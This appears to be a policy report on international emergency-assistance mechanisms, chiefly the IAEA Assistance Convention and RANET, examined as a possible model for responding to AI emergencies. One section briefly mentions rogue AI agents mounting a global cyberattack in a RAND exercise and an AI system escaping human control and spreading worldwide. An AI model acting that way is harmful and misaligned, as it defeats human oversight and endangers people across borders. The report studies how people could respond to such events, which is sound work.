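# Standing international arrangements for joint emergency action, and what an AI mechanism could borrow from them

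## What counts as a standing mechanism for joint emergency action

A joint-action mechanism is an arrangement that states or agencies make before any emergency, to act together or lend each other resources when one comes. Governments have set up such mechanisms for nuclear accidents, oil shortages, natural disasters, epidemics, sunken submarines and cyber attacks. Among the best known is the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), usually called the Assistance Convention, which has been in force since February 1987. Another is the emergency oil system of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-consuming countries founded in 1974. A third is the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters (the Charter), under which space agencies supply free satellite images after disasters.

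States also deal with each other in emergencies in two looser ways. Under a notification regime, their only obligation is to warn or inform each other. In an improvised response, governments offer teams and supplies after the disaster has happened and work out the terms as they go. A real emergency usually involves all of these, since a warning tends to come before a request for help, and governments improvise on top of whatever they had prepared. A joint-action mechanism differs from the rest in how much its members settled beforehand.

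### A duty to warn and an arrangement to help

Two treaties that followed the Chornobyl reactor accident of April 1986, one arranging warnings and the other help, show the difference well because the same states negotiated them together. The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, adopted both on 26 September 1986.

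Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986), a state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, when an accident in its nuclear facilities or activities releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state must promptly provide the accident's time and place, its cause as far as anyone knows it, the make-up and height of the release, the weather that will carry it, and the protective measures outside the site. It must also send further information as the situation develops and keep a contact point available at all hours. Article 3 lets states choose whether to give notice of other nuclear accidents.

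A neighbour that receives such a notice gains time and data, so it can keep people indoors or start testing food, but it has no claim on anyone else's teams or equipment. Even the article headed "Assistance to States Parties" covers only monitoring. On request, the IAEA will study whether a radiation monitoring system could be set up in a country that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear country outside the treaty. States accepted these duties quickly. The treaty needed the consent of only three states and entered into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had signed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

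The Assistance Convention covers the help that follows a warning. According to the Centre for International Law's unofficial text of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a party that needs help may ask any other party or the IAEA for it, whether or not the accident began on its own territory. A state that receives a request must promptly decide and say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Each party must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of its capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials it could make available to others.

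The convention belongs among joint-action mechanisms because it lets a government in trouble find out what help exists and whom to call, and most of the legal terms are in place before the first aircraft leaves. One could reasonably object that this is hardly joint action, since the parties are bound only to list the help available, answer requests and accept a set of legal terms. Sending help remains voluntary.

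The IAEA runs a separate system for each of the two treaties. States send warnings over a secure platform called USIE, and they offer and receive help through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), the register and procedure for carrying out the Assistance Convention. The IAEA's *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response* reports that RANET had been activated several times in a decade. Most of these cases were far smaller than a reactor accident, such as workers exposed to an industrial or medical radiation source.

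### Help that governments improvise

The article headings of the Assistance Convention list what governments without a prior agreement have to negotiate during an emergency. They have to settle who directs the foreign team, who pays for it, whether a local court can try its members if something goes wrong, whether its equipment may cross a third country on the way, and who compensates the family of a rescuer who dies. None of these questions is hard to answer in advance, but in the first days of a disaster they take up the attention of the same few officials who are trying to manage it.

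Governments that improvise can fit their response to the emergency they see, whereas a standing mechanism may have prepared for a different one. The main argument against improvising is that it takes too long. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, starts from the view that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chatham House observes that crises seldom produce new mechanisms and more often activate existing ones, and it judges that complete improvisation would probably be "too protracted for an AI crisis". Its evidence comes from other fields, including the WannaCry ransomware attack, the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, so the judgement about AI is an extrapolation.

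Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which diplomats draft in calm conditions and governments adopt when a crisis makes them willing. Its example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A complete American-led draft existed years before governments agreed in 2016 on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. Such a draft saves drafting time, but until governments adopt it they have promised nothing, so it is not yet a joint-action mechanism. Kigali is also not much of a guide to emergencies, because it took years to gain enough political support for an agreement.

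A summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026 produced two more proposals that fall outside the definition. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for greater openness about serious AI incidents and near misses. In a treaty, this would be a notification regime. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI systems, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. These pools would be for everyday use rather than emergencies.

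### Seven working parts

Mechanisms for oil, satellites and submarines look different, but they can be compared by breaking each into seven parts. The table defines these parts and sets the two nuclear treaties side by side.

| Working part | Meaning | Assistance Convention | Early Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled resource | The teams, stocks, equipment or data that members have agreed in advance to make available | Experts, equipment and materials that states list with the IAEA | None |
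| Trigger | The event that allows or obliges members to act | A nuclear or radiological emergency in which a state needs help | An accident whose release may cross a border and affect safety there |
| Decision rule | Who decides to act, and whether a member may refuse | The affected state decides to ask; each state it asks decides whether to help | No choice: the state where the accident happened must notify |
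| Command | Who directs the people and equipment once they are at work | The requesting state, within its territory | None |
| Legal protection | Immunities and liability rules that cover the helpers | Immunity from arrest and lawsuits, unless a state has opted out | None |
| Rehearsal | Exercises that members hold before any emergency | IAEA convention exercises | IAEA convention exercises |
| Ending | How the action stops and what happens to the resource afterwards | Either side may request an end in writing; equipment goes back to its owner | No joint action to end; updates cover the end of the emergency |

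A trigger is an event in the world, and a decision rule determines who may respond to it and how freely. Under the Early Notification Convention, a state has no further choice once the trigger's conditions hold, though it will usually be the first to know whether they do. The Assistance Convention has a loose trigger and leaves two discretionary decisions after it. Activation is the formal step that sets a mechanism in motion for a particular emergency. A mechanism with a precise trigger can still activate late if many members have to agree first.

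Under the Assistance Convention, the state where assistance is given commands it. A country downwind of a damaged reactor may call for help on its own soil, but the treaty gives it no right to send a team to the reactor unless the state that owns the reactor asks. The convention is designed to limit the consequences of an accident wherever a government wants help, and it gives nobody the power to deal with the source against the will of the state where it lies. This limit also matters for emergencies other than nuclear accidents.

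Legal protection affects whether help comes at all, because a government that lends specialists wants to know beforehand that a foreign prosecutor will not detain them over an honest mistake. Under the treaty text from the Centre for International Law, a state may declare when it joins that it is not bound by the main immunities, the rules on claims, or both. An assisting state therefore has to check which of these provisions bind the state it is helping.

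Notification regimes and joint-action mechanisms overlap most in their use of exercises. According to the IAEA's *International operational arrangements*, regular exercises of varying difficulty test the communication procedures under both nuclear treaties, including messages that contact points must be able to answer around the clock. Exercises do not require pooled resources. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on AI governance, includes a criterion for having taken part in multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. A country could meet this criterion without having agreed to lend engineers to anyone.

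The end of a joint action gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks easy. Lent teams have to go home, and the lenders may want them back while the requesting state still needs them. If members have released a stock, somebody must refill it. Under the Assistance Convention, lent equipment must go back to its owner, and once either side has asked to stop, the two must consult on how to conclude the assistance properly.

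### Three forms of pooling

Of the seven parts, the pooled resource does most to shape the others, and it comes in three forms.

Under the Assistance Convention, governments lend teams of experts on request. The experts normally work for their own government, and they travel or advise from home when another government asks for help. Such a pool costs little to maintain because the member governments would employ these people anyway. However, a listed team may be unavailable because it is busy or because its own government wants it at home during an emergency that threatens several countries at once. Submarine rescue and many pools of cyber responders work in broadly the same way.

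One type of standing mechanism obliges members to hold stocks before an emergency. IEA members must keep oil in reserve, and they release it onto the market through a joint decision that the agency calls a collective action. Holding the oil costs money every year, even when there is no emergency, but it ensures that members have oil to release when they decide to act. Emergency vaccine stockpiles are similar in that the doses exist before the outbreak, but a small committee decides who receives them.

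The third form is a service that members supply through a single call point, as under the Charter. The caller does not need to know which agency has a satellite overhead, because the members work that out among themselves. No foreign team has to enter the country, which avoids most of the difficulties over command and immunity.

The forms also differ in how use affects the resource. A lent team can help only one country at a time, but it comes back. A barrel of oil can be used only once. A satellite image can go to any number of users, so members have less reason to hold it back, and allocation is less of a problem than with vaccines.

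### Why the question arises for AI

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system is causing or about to cause serious harm across borders and people must stop or contain it quickly. The developer may be in one country while copies of the system run in data centres in several others, and a government can order machines off only where it has authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that AI deployments across national and organisational boundaries leave some hazards difficult for any single actor to manage. Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about what these systems do and how they fail. A government may therefore lack facts even about systems within its own borders. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which participants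 played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely, and one of their three priorities was to have a detailed response plan before the crisis. These opinions came from people advising a single government in an invented scenario, and they do not establish that a plan shared with other states would have worked. The case for looking beyond one government rests more on jurisdiction. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if an AI system outside human control has established itself around the world, the response will require states either to coordinate or to violate each other's sovereignty.

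## How countries request and receive help in a nuclear emergency

### A treaty in five months

A reactor at the Chornobyl power plant exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, at the end of a three-day special session, the IAEA's General Conference adopted the Assistance Convention. That is very fast for a treaty that deals with liability, immunity and the movement of foreign teams. One reason is that delegates could turn much of an existing model into binding articles. The agency had issued guidelines in 1984 for governments that wanted to write mutual emergency assistance agreements, and the convention's preamble refers to them in the text that the IAEA circulated in November 1986. Chatham House's advice to keep finished drafts ready for a crisis fits this case better than it fits the Kigali Amendment, because here a disaster created the political will and officials already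 had material to work from.

Like the Early Notification Convention, the Assistance Convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. It obtained this in January 1987 and took effect in February, four months after the other treaty. Governments may have found it easier to promise a warning than to accept terms for foreign teams on their soil, but parliamentary timetables could also explain so short a gap.

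### Duties under Articles 2, 4 and 5

Under Article 2, a state that asks for help must specify what kind it needs and how much. Where practicable, it must also give the assisting party enough information to judge whether it can meet the request. A government may not know what it needs in the first hours of an accident, so the article also lets the two parties work out the scope together. A state may also ask another country to treat its injured or temporarily take in people it has to move out of danger.

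A state that receives a request has one firm duty, which is to answer promptly, though the convention sets no specific deadline. It need not help or give reasons for refusing. The duty to answer still has some practical value, because a prompt refusal lets a government with a damaged reactor seek help elsewhere sooner.

The voluntary rule makes planning harder, because a requesting state cannot count on any particular team. The argument for it is that governments will list more of what they own if listing something does not commit them to send it. This is plausible, but it cannot be tested from the convention's history, because there is no version of the treaty with binding help to compare it with.

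When a state requests help, the IAEA must make available any resources it has set aside for the purpose, promptly pass the request to states and organisations that may have what is needed, and coordinate the help internationally if the requesting state wants that. IAEA member states can request this help even if they have not joined the convention.

Article 4 requires each party to name the authorities that may request help and accept offers, and to keep a contact point available continuously. The IAEA circulates these details and any changes to them. War can still cut this channel, on which both nuclear treaties depend. In March 2026, during military operations in Iran and the wider region, the IAEA's Director General told its Board of Governors that the agency's emergency centre was trying to reach Iran's nuclear regulator and had received no response so far (IAEA, 2026). The agency had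 no indication at that point that nuclear facilities had been hit, so the lack of response did not delay any known request for help.

Between emergencies, Article 5 has the IAEA collect and distribute information about available experts, equipment and materials. On request, the agency also helps governments with emergency plans, legislation and training programmes. It can provide resources for a first assessment of an accident. None of these functions allows it to send a team to a country that has not asked for one.

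### From the treaty to a register

Article 2 requires parties to tell the IAEA which experts and instruments they could lend, but a list does not by itself produce a team ready to leave at short notice. The agency set up the Emergency Response Network (ERNET) to provide such teams only in 2000, fourteen years after the treaty. According to the IAEA's *Assistance Regardless of Distance*, ERNET's main purpose was to deploy qualified teams rapidly and on a regional basis.

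ERNET did not attract enough members. National authorities recommended in June 2003 that the IAEA look for ways to improve participation, and experts drew up a new concept in March 2004. The IAEA manual *Response and Assistance Network* (2018) reports that the authorities accepted it in July 2005 as a solution to the "critical issues that had been hindering participation". The manual's 2006 edition replaced ERNET with RANET. The first version of the register therefore needed a thorough redesign within about five years, even though the treaty behind it was long settled.

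The manual, whose 2018 edition the agency has been revising, describes how a state registers. Its competent authority, usually the nuclear regulator or a similar body, fills in a form that describes its "national assistance capabilities", meaning the experts, equipment and materials it could make available. The first application goes to the IAEA through the foreign ministry or the country's permanent mission in Vienna. The manual sorts capabilities into eight areas:

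- advice on damaged nuclear installations
- search for and recovery of lost radioactive sources
- radiation surveys
- sampling and analysis
- assessment of radiological consequences
- decontamination
- medical support
- estimates of the doses that people have received

For each capability, the manual sets out the functions, the expertise and resources, and examples of the results a requesting state should receive. A common description is important because a government may have to combine results from a Swedish survey team and a French laboratory, and it needs to know they will be compatible.

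The IAEA checks each application against the specifications and gives written reasons if it cannot register a capability. States must update their entries at least every two years, or sooner if they lose important resources. A registered state can also invite an IAEA team to review its capabilities. If the reviewers find that a capability is not good enough for international work, the agency removes its certification until the state has fixed the problem at its own expense. However, a review happens only if the state offering the capability requests it, so a state that keeps its entries current but never invites reviewers may have weaknesses that nobody outside knows about.

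To prepare, team members need valid passports, current vaccinations, medical clearance and a signed statement that they are willing to go. If an accident or disaster has destroyed local infrastructure, a team should bring its own food, water and protective equipment for the first 72 hours. The IAEA also encourages states to obtain an ATA Carnet, a customs document that lets their instruments enter 86 countries and territories without duties if the equipment leaves within twelve months. Customs clearance is one of the few causes of delay that a lender can largely remove in advance.

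Assistance under the convention remains voluntary even for states that have registered. When a request comes, each state's competent authority decides whether its people and equipment are available. States outside the convention may also register.

### Resources that belong to companies

Private companies own some of the most useful equipment, including generators, cooling and purification systems, robots, aircraft and shielding. The competent authority of the company's country, rather than the company itself, must certify that the equipment is suitable and then register it. The state must also make sure that the certification stays current.

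Under this arrangement, the requesting state deals with a single government, which has vouched for the equipment. The IAEA can also help assess whether an item suits the accident, if the requesting state wishes. The manual encourages states to record quantities, specifications and means of transport, so that a foreign engineer can see whether, say, a pump will fit. It leaves the relationship between the government and the company to national arrangements, so whether an owner must hand over a robot in an emergency, or may keep it for a paying customer, depends on what the owner has agreed with its government.

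The United Arab Emirates, for example, has registered the capabilities of its nuclear regulator, the Nawah Energy Company, a quality and conformity council, and two hospitals, according to ThePrint's *UAE joins International Atomic Energy Agency Response and Assistance Network*. Any help the country gives remains subject to its own approval process. Nawah operates the Barakah nuclear power plant, so its specialists have the daily experience with reactors that another country would want, but they are also the people the Emirates would need first if something went wrong at Barakah.

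### From request to signed plan

A country's competent authority or its permanent mission in Vienna can send a request for help. The IAEA prefers to receive it through an online form on its USIE platform, then by fax, and then by a call to its 24-hour telephone line. The sender gives the place and time of the emergency, the organisation in charge of the response and a contact person for the IAEA, and says which of the eight kinds of help the country needs.

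At the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, the Emergency Response Manager checks that the request concerns a nuclear or radiological emergency and appoints an Assistance Officer to handle the case. The officer first searches the register. If it contains nothing suitable, the officer may contact states that have shown the right capability in past exercises or emergencies. The network can therefore use teams that are not on the register, but nobody will have checked their details in advance.

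If the requesting state cannot say clearly what it needs, the officer may recommend an assessment mission, a first team that gathers facts on the ground. According to the IAEA's *International assistance*, the mission also gives immediate advice and recommends whether to send more teams. Sending it first delays the main team somewhat, but reduces the risk that countries send survey equipment when the local hospital needs burns specialists.

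The officer then alerts the national warning points of states that might help, which pass the message to their competent authorities. A state with resources to spare submits an offer, including any financial conditions. The requesting state chooses which offers to accept.

The Assistance Officer then drafts an Assistance Action Plan with the requesting state and the states that will send help. The plan covers the tasks, dates, team members and their leader, money, immunities, confidentiality and safety. The requesting state, every assisting state, the IAEA and any international organisation taking part all sign it. Once the requesting state has accepted the plan, the IAEA asks the assisting states to activate their resources. Later changes also have to go through all the parties.

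A single signed plan prevents the disputes that improvised missions tend to cause, because every party has seen the same tasks and terms before a team leaves. But the slowest signatory can hold up the rest. To deal with this, the manual requires assisting states to identify in advance who may sign, and it waives the plan when a country wants only information or advice. The manual's chapter on operations, though, sets no time limit for offers, signatures or a team's departure. The chapter's only deadlines are for the reports due after the help ends.

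### Teams in the field and support from home

Help takes two basic forms. A Field Assistance Team travels to the requesting state with its equipment. Remote support, which RANET calls External Based Support, comes from laboratories, hospitals or offices in the assisting state. Remote specialists might model how an accident will develop, advise doctors treating radiation burns, or analyse samples that a field team has collected. They need no visas, and they can usually start sooner and work for more than one country.

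In a complex emergency, the IAEA combines several teams into a Joint Assistance Team. The field team leaders and an IAEA representative command it on the scene, under a mission leader agreed on by all parties. Under the convention, the requesting state keeps overall direction within its country.

Any party can withdraw at any time after consultation. The IAEA can also declare the assistance over if conditions remain unsafe or if the requesting state does not comply with the plan. The mission leader then writes a first report, in most cases within one week, on what happened and what the teams did. Within 60 days the IAEA produces a fuller report covering the history of the event and its lessons. By default this second report goes only to the requesting state and those who helped. Other members of the network can see it in confidence if the parties agree, and a public version also needs their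 consent. These terms probably make governments more willing to ask for help, but they leave outsiders with much less information about how quickly the system works.

### Lia, Georgia, 2001–02

One public case shows the sequence with dates. On 2 December 2001, three men from the Georgian village of Lia were collecting firewood in the forest when they found two hot metal objects. They kept the objects nearby overnight for warmth and fell ill within hours. The objects were strontium-90 sources from abandoned Soviet-era generators, which turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity for remote equipment.

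Georgia asked the IAEA for help in January 2002, after doctors recognised radiation sickness. Foreign specialists and the agency helped the Georgian authorities plan the recovery of the sources. On 2 and 3 February, Georgian workers took turns of about forty seconds each beside the sources and moved them into a shielded container. Two of the men with radiation sickness were treated abroad, one in Paris and the other in Moscow. Article 2 covers this kind of help. One of the patients died in May 2004. The IAEA published a full account of the accident in 2014.

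The recovery came two months after the men found the sources, and Georgia requested help about halfway through that time. No assistance system could have shortened the first month, because nobody in authority knew there was a radiological emergency. Preparation took up most of the second month, because working a minute too long could injure someone. Lia was also a small emergency in a country that had little specialist equipment and good reason to ask for more.

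### Why nobody used the network for Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, the largest nuclear accident since Chornobyl. No state requested help under the Assistance Convention, and RANET played no part in the response. The IAEA manual records this in its foreword but does not explain it.

The immediate cause is that the system starts only with a request, and Japan did not make one. Japan did accept help from abroad, notably from the United States, but arranged it directly with the governments involved. The convention allows that, and the manual recognises that states can use bilateral channels alongside RANET. Japan had close allies, a large nuclear industry and its own radiation laboratories, so it had less need of a multilateral register than Georgia did.

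The contents of the register may have mattered too. In 2011 RANET could offer help with measuring contamination and treating patients, but it had no functional area for work at a damaged nuclear installation. Japan's most urgent problem was to regain control of reactors that had lost their cooling. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan could have asked for any kind of help under the convention, registered or not, and it also did not ask for the kinds that RANET did cover. Other reasons are possible, such as a wish to keep control or a lack of time to deal with another channel, but the manual contains no evidence for any of them.

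The IAEA changed the register after the accident. Its member states endorsed an action plan on nuclear safety in September 2011, and a meeting of experts in January 2012 concluded that there was "a need to fully utilize RANET". The 2013 edition of the manual added a section on help and advice at nuclear installations. States can now register people who know the design or operation of a particular type of reactor and can advise, in the field or remotely, on the condition of a plant and how to regain control of it. The section also covers robots and drones for places too hot or too radioactive for people. In December 2012 the IAEA and Fukushima Prefecture signed a memorandum on a training centre for the network in the prefecture.

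These changes fill the gap in what states can offer, but help must still begin with a request, so a future government in Japan's position could again leave the network unused. The 2018 edition also widened the range of emergencies for which a state might ask for help, since it applies to nuclear and radiological emergencies "regardless of their origin", including deliberate acts.

The system has since been used to help a country at war, which its founders hardly had in mind. The IAEA reported that its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told national authorities in June 2022 that the agency had provided all its assistance to Ukraine through the framework of the two nuclear conventions. Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE’s emergency response to May 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates requested an advisory mission after an incident at Barakah on 17 May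 2026. The mission finished in October and found that the operator had managed the incident effectively. A government can request this kind of later review without admitting that it needs emergency help.

### The size of the network and its exercises

RANET has grown slowly. India became the 35th country to register in early 2020, and by February 2026 the network had 43 members, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Capacity Building Centre’s Workshop on Communication with the Public* (2026). In principle, these members stand ready to help all other countries. The convention has well over a hundred parties, so most of them have registered nothing in RANET. Many of those are small or have no nuclear industry, and a state's duty to list resources extends only as far as its capabilities.

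States rarely request help, and they send warnings and reports much more often. In the year to June 2025, they communicated 35 events over USIE, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). The same report mentions "recent requests for equipment through RANET", which suggests that some governments now want equipment more than visiting experts.

Real cases are few and mostly small, so the IAEA relies on exercises to test whether the system could handle a reactor accident. These convention exercises, or ConvEx, have three levels of difficulty. The agency ran thirteen in the year to June 2025. At least six of these dealt with assessing an accident or informing the public, so states practise lending each other teams less often than the total suggests.

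ConvEx-3 is the highest level of exercise and takes place every three to five years. Romania hosted the seventh on 24 and 25 June 2025, simulating a severe accident at its Cernavodă power plant over 36 hours. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise* reported. They practised making decisions in real time, sending emergency messages and coordinating under both conventions.

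Romania also made a simulated request for assistance. In response, field teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States practised radiation monitoring at Cernavodă, and the IAEA coordinated measurements on the ground and from the air. Other specialists worked from their home countries. In a parallel exercise, Lithuanian laboratories analysed environmental samples and data from an air filter that the IAEA had provided, according to VATESI, the country's nuclear safety regulator.

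The exercise was a serious test of procedures, because eight countries had to bring people and instruments to one place and produce measurements that others could use. It was a much weaker test of whether countries would send help. The IAEA had published the dates in *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* when it invited states to register, and it held a preparatory workshop in May, so the teams had arranged to be available. In a real accident that spread a radioactive cloud over several countries, some of the same governments might keep their teams at home, and an exercise with volunteers cannot show how many would.

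At the close of the exercise, the IAEA stressed timely information sharing, accurate assessment and effective communication with the public, and said it would collect feedback for a final report. These themes do not show how quickly or how well participants acted. A more specific result is that the agency and the states that sent field teams continued revising the RANET manual, including the templates for the Assistance Action Plan, work the agency linked to recent requests for equipment. A plan for a visiting team must cover team leaders, field safety and a return date, while a plan for a shipment of generators must cover different matters, such as who will install them and whether they will be returned.

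Earlier exercises have led to similar changes. After a ConvEx-3 exercise in 2013 and a survey of members in 2016, the IAEA added new capabilities to the 2018 manual, including mapping radiation measurements. Five years from exercise to manual is slow, but the lessons did become part of the rules that teams work by.

The later exercise in Japan focused more narrowly on the joint team. From 9 to 13 March 2026, experts from France, Romania, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Sweden, Thailand, Ukraine and the United States trained together at the centre in Fukushima Prefecture. They measured radiation in the field, including at the interim storage facilities, then managed and analysed the data and practised turning it into recommendations for protecting the public. A mixed team could most easily disagree at that last step, since experts who accept the same reading may still differ on whether to evacuate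 a town. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the programme and its aims but does not report how closely the participants' measurements or recommendations matched.

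## Command, costs, liability and secrecy when foreign teams help

Articles 3 and 6 to 11 of the Assistance Convention cover command, secrecy, costs and liability. Two governments can agree on different terms for command and claims, so the Convention's rules on these matter most when the governments haven't had time to negotiate.

These articles apply only to states that have joined the treaty. Georgia became a party in 2018, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, so they did not bind it when foreign specialists helped with the radioactive sources at Lia in 2002. Any legal protection those specialists had must have come from other agreements or from Georgian law.

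### Who gives the orders

Article 3 divides command between the two sides. The requesting state has overall direction, and the assisting side should name, in consultation with that state, a person who keeps immediate supervision over the assisting staff and equipment. For example, the requesting state's authorities might decide which villages to survey first, while the team leader decides how to use the instruments and when a member has received too much radiation to go on.

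The requesting state must also protect the visitors and their equipment and, as far as it can, provide local facilities. The IAEA manual for RANET includes a sample plan for a fictional country, State E, which hosts field teams from three countries while laboratories in a fourth support them from home. State E provides free hotels, transport, power supplies and, if necessary, a translator. If patients go abroad for treatment, the country that treats them coordinates the help on its own territory.

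Article 3 does not settle what happens if the host wants work done that the team leader considers unsafe. Under the specimen plan, nobody carries out an activity in unsafe conditions, and the mission leader looks for an acceptable alternative with the local authorities. If they find none, the assisting state can, after consultation, request an end to the assistance under Article 11. Article 11 sets no notice period, so a government could lose a survey team while it is still deciding whom to evacuate.

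### What the visitors may reveal

Experts who help at a damaged reactor may see its design, its security arrangements and its operator's mistakes. Under Article 6, both sides must protect confidential information they obtain through the assistance and use it only for that assistance. The rule on publicity is less strict, because the assisting side only has to "make every effort to coordinate" with the requesting state before telling the public about its help.

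The IAEA's specimen plan is much stricter. All parties treat everything they learn, and the mission's reports, as classified until they agree on release. Team members may not speak to the media before, during or after the mission unless State E has agreed and the IAEA's press office has been consulted. The parties may still use the reports to describe their own roles and share lessons if they leave out medical and other sensitive data.

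Secrecy helps the team get access. Under the manual, the requesting state is expected to let the team see all the people, places and information it needs, and few governments would do so if the findings might be published abroad the next day. Secrecy becomes a problem when a visiting team learns something its own population needs to know, such as a contamination reading close to the border. The convention does not define confidential information, and Article 6 has no exception for public safety in other countries. Under the Early Notification Convention, the state where the accident happened must warn its neighbours. If a visiting team thinks its host is warning them too late, it has no clear right under Article 6 to warn them itself.

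### Who pays for the mission

Article 7 lets the assisting state help for free or charge for its help. In deciding, it must consider the type of accident, where it began, and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If it charges, the requesting state must reimburse its costs promptly after receiving the bill. The assisting state can waive or postpone payment at any time.

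The place where the accident began is only one factor in this decision. A country that suffers fallout from a neighbour's reactor and asks for help may therefore have to pay for that help, then recover the money from the neighbour under some other treaty or law.

Governments have different expectations about who pays. When the United States ratified the convention, it declared that it will expect reimbursement unless it explicitly specifies otherwise or waives it. Egypt declared that it reads Article 7 as requiring special attention to developing countries. The IAEA can reduce the problem by paying to mobilise and deploy a mission, as it does in the specimen plan. Three of the four assisting countries in that plan charge nothing, and the fourth wants payment for any specialised hospital treatment. State E knows these terms before it signs, but not how large the hospital bill will be.

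### Immunity, transit and claims

Article 8 places a general duty on the requesting state to give foreign personnel the privileges and immunities they need for their work. Under its second paragraph, that state may not arrest, detain, prosecute or sue them for anything they do or fail to do while performing their duties. This protection covers only people whom the assisting side has notified to the requesting state and whom that state has accepted. They are also exempt from taxes connected with the work. The third paragraph exempts their equipment from duties and protects it from seizure.

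A foreign team must obey local law and stay out of domestic affairs. The requesting state need not give immunity to its own nationals or permanent residents, so a local driver the team hires may have none.

Teams and equipment may also have to cross other countries, and an assisting state cannot count on being allowed to take the shortest route. Article 9 requires each party only to "seek to facilitate" their transit when asked. Saudi Arabia has declared that it will not be bound to do even this unless it has diplomatic relations with the states concerned, and Syria has a reservation about the whole article.

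Article 10 deals with claims. If the assistance causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment within the requesting state's territory or an area under its control, that state has four duties:

- It may not sue the assisting side.
- It must deal with lawsuits and claims that third parties bring against the assisting side.
- It must hold the assisting side harmless, which means that it bears the cost of those claims.
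- It must compensate the assisting side for the death or injury of its personnel and for lost or damaged equipment, apart from consumables.

The article makes an exception for wilful misconduct by the individuals who caused the harm. The requesting state also has no duty under this paragraph to cover damage in a third country, for example if a helicopter crashes there on its way to the mission.

These rules put nearly all the financial risk on the government that is already in trouble. The argument for this is that the helpers come voluntarily, often without pay, and would probably stay at home if one mistake could cost them millions. But a poor country may have to pay for the carelessness of a rich country's team that it had no influence in selecting or training. Governments that wanted to avoid this could refuse the rules when they joined, and many did.

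### How many states have opted out

A state can use a declaration to reject all or part of the second and third paragraphs of Article 8, or to accept the duties in Article 10 except in cases of gross negligence, meaning serious carelessness that falls short of intent. It can withdraw the declaration at any time.

By July 2026 the convention had 131 parties, 127 of them states. In the declarations that the Dutch treaty database reproduces, 20 states reject the specific immunities in Article 8 outright and 24 reject the duties in Article 10. Eighteen states reject both, including Canada, France, India, Iran, South Korea and Spain. Another eight, among them China, Finland and Italy, limit Article 10 in cases of gross negligence or in a similar way. About a dozen more limit Article 8. Norway, for instance, does not grant immunity from civil lawsuits, and Japan excludes certain taxes.

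About three-quarters of the states have therefore accepted Article 10 without limits of their own. The exceptions include some of the states with the largest nuclear industries, where an accident could require many foreign teams. These states are also better able to manage alone, so their limits may matter less in practice than they appear to. Ukraine and Romania have rejected only the convention's procedures for settling disputes, so in a real accident at Cernavodă, Romania would owe full protection to teams like those that came for the 2025 exercise.

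A state that opts out can also reduce the protection its own experts have abroad. The United States applies the rules to another party only as far as that party has accepted them, and Britain does much the same for immunities. Canadian engineers at a damaged American reactor could not rely on the specific immunities in Article 8, because Canada refuses them to American engineers. They might still be protected under a separate agreement between the two countries, which the convention leaves intact.

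A state that opts out still owes foreign teams some protection, because the convention has no procedure for rejecting the general duty at the start of Article 8 to grant "necessary" privileges. But the text does not say which privileges are necessary. Italy has declared that the general duty covers only what the later paragraphs specify, and Syria also has a reservation about it. A team leader would find it hard to rely on such a vague duty in a local court.

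### Who pays for a broken greenhouse

Suppose a foreign team is driving its mobile laboratory to a contaminated area when the driver misjudges a bend and hits a commercial greenhouse. The crash causes €200,000 of damage to the building and €80,000 to the vehicle. The driver was careless but did not intend harm. The outcome depends on what the requesting state accepted when it joined.

| Requesting state's position | Greenhouse (€200,000) | Vehicle (€80,000) | The driver |
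|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts Articles 8 and 10 in full | Requesting state bears the valid claim | Requesting state compensates the assisting state | Immune from arrest and lawsuits |
| Excludes gross negligence from Article 10 | Requesting state, unless the driver was grossly negligent | Same | Immune |
| Rejects the Article 10 duties but keeps the Article 8 immunities | Local law decides; the assisting state or its insurer may have to pay | Assisting state has no claim under Article 10 | Immune |
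| Rejects both | Local law decides; the owner may also sue the driver | Assisting state has no claim under Article 10 | Open to lawsuits and, in principle, prosecution |

With full acceptance, the grower deals with her own government, and the foreign team can return to work. Her right to compensation still comes from local law, but Article 10 determines who bears the cost.

If a victim's government has rejected Article 10, she may have to sue a foreign state. That state might argue that local courts have no jurisdiction over it. Many legal systems reject this argument for damage done on their own soil, but she could wait years for a ruling. The opt-out may therefore leave both the victim and the helpers worse off. Sweden's declaration instead reserves the right, when a member of the assisting team caused damage intentionally or through gross negligence, to reclaim from that person the money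 Sweden has paid out.

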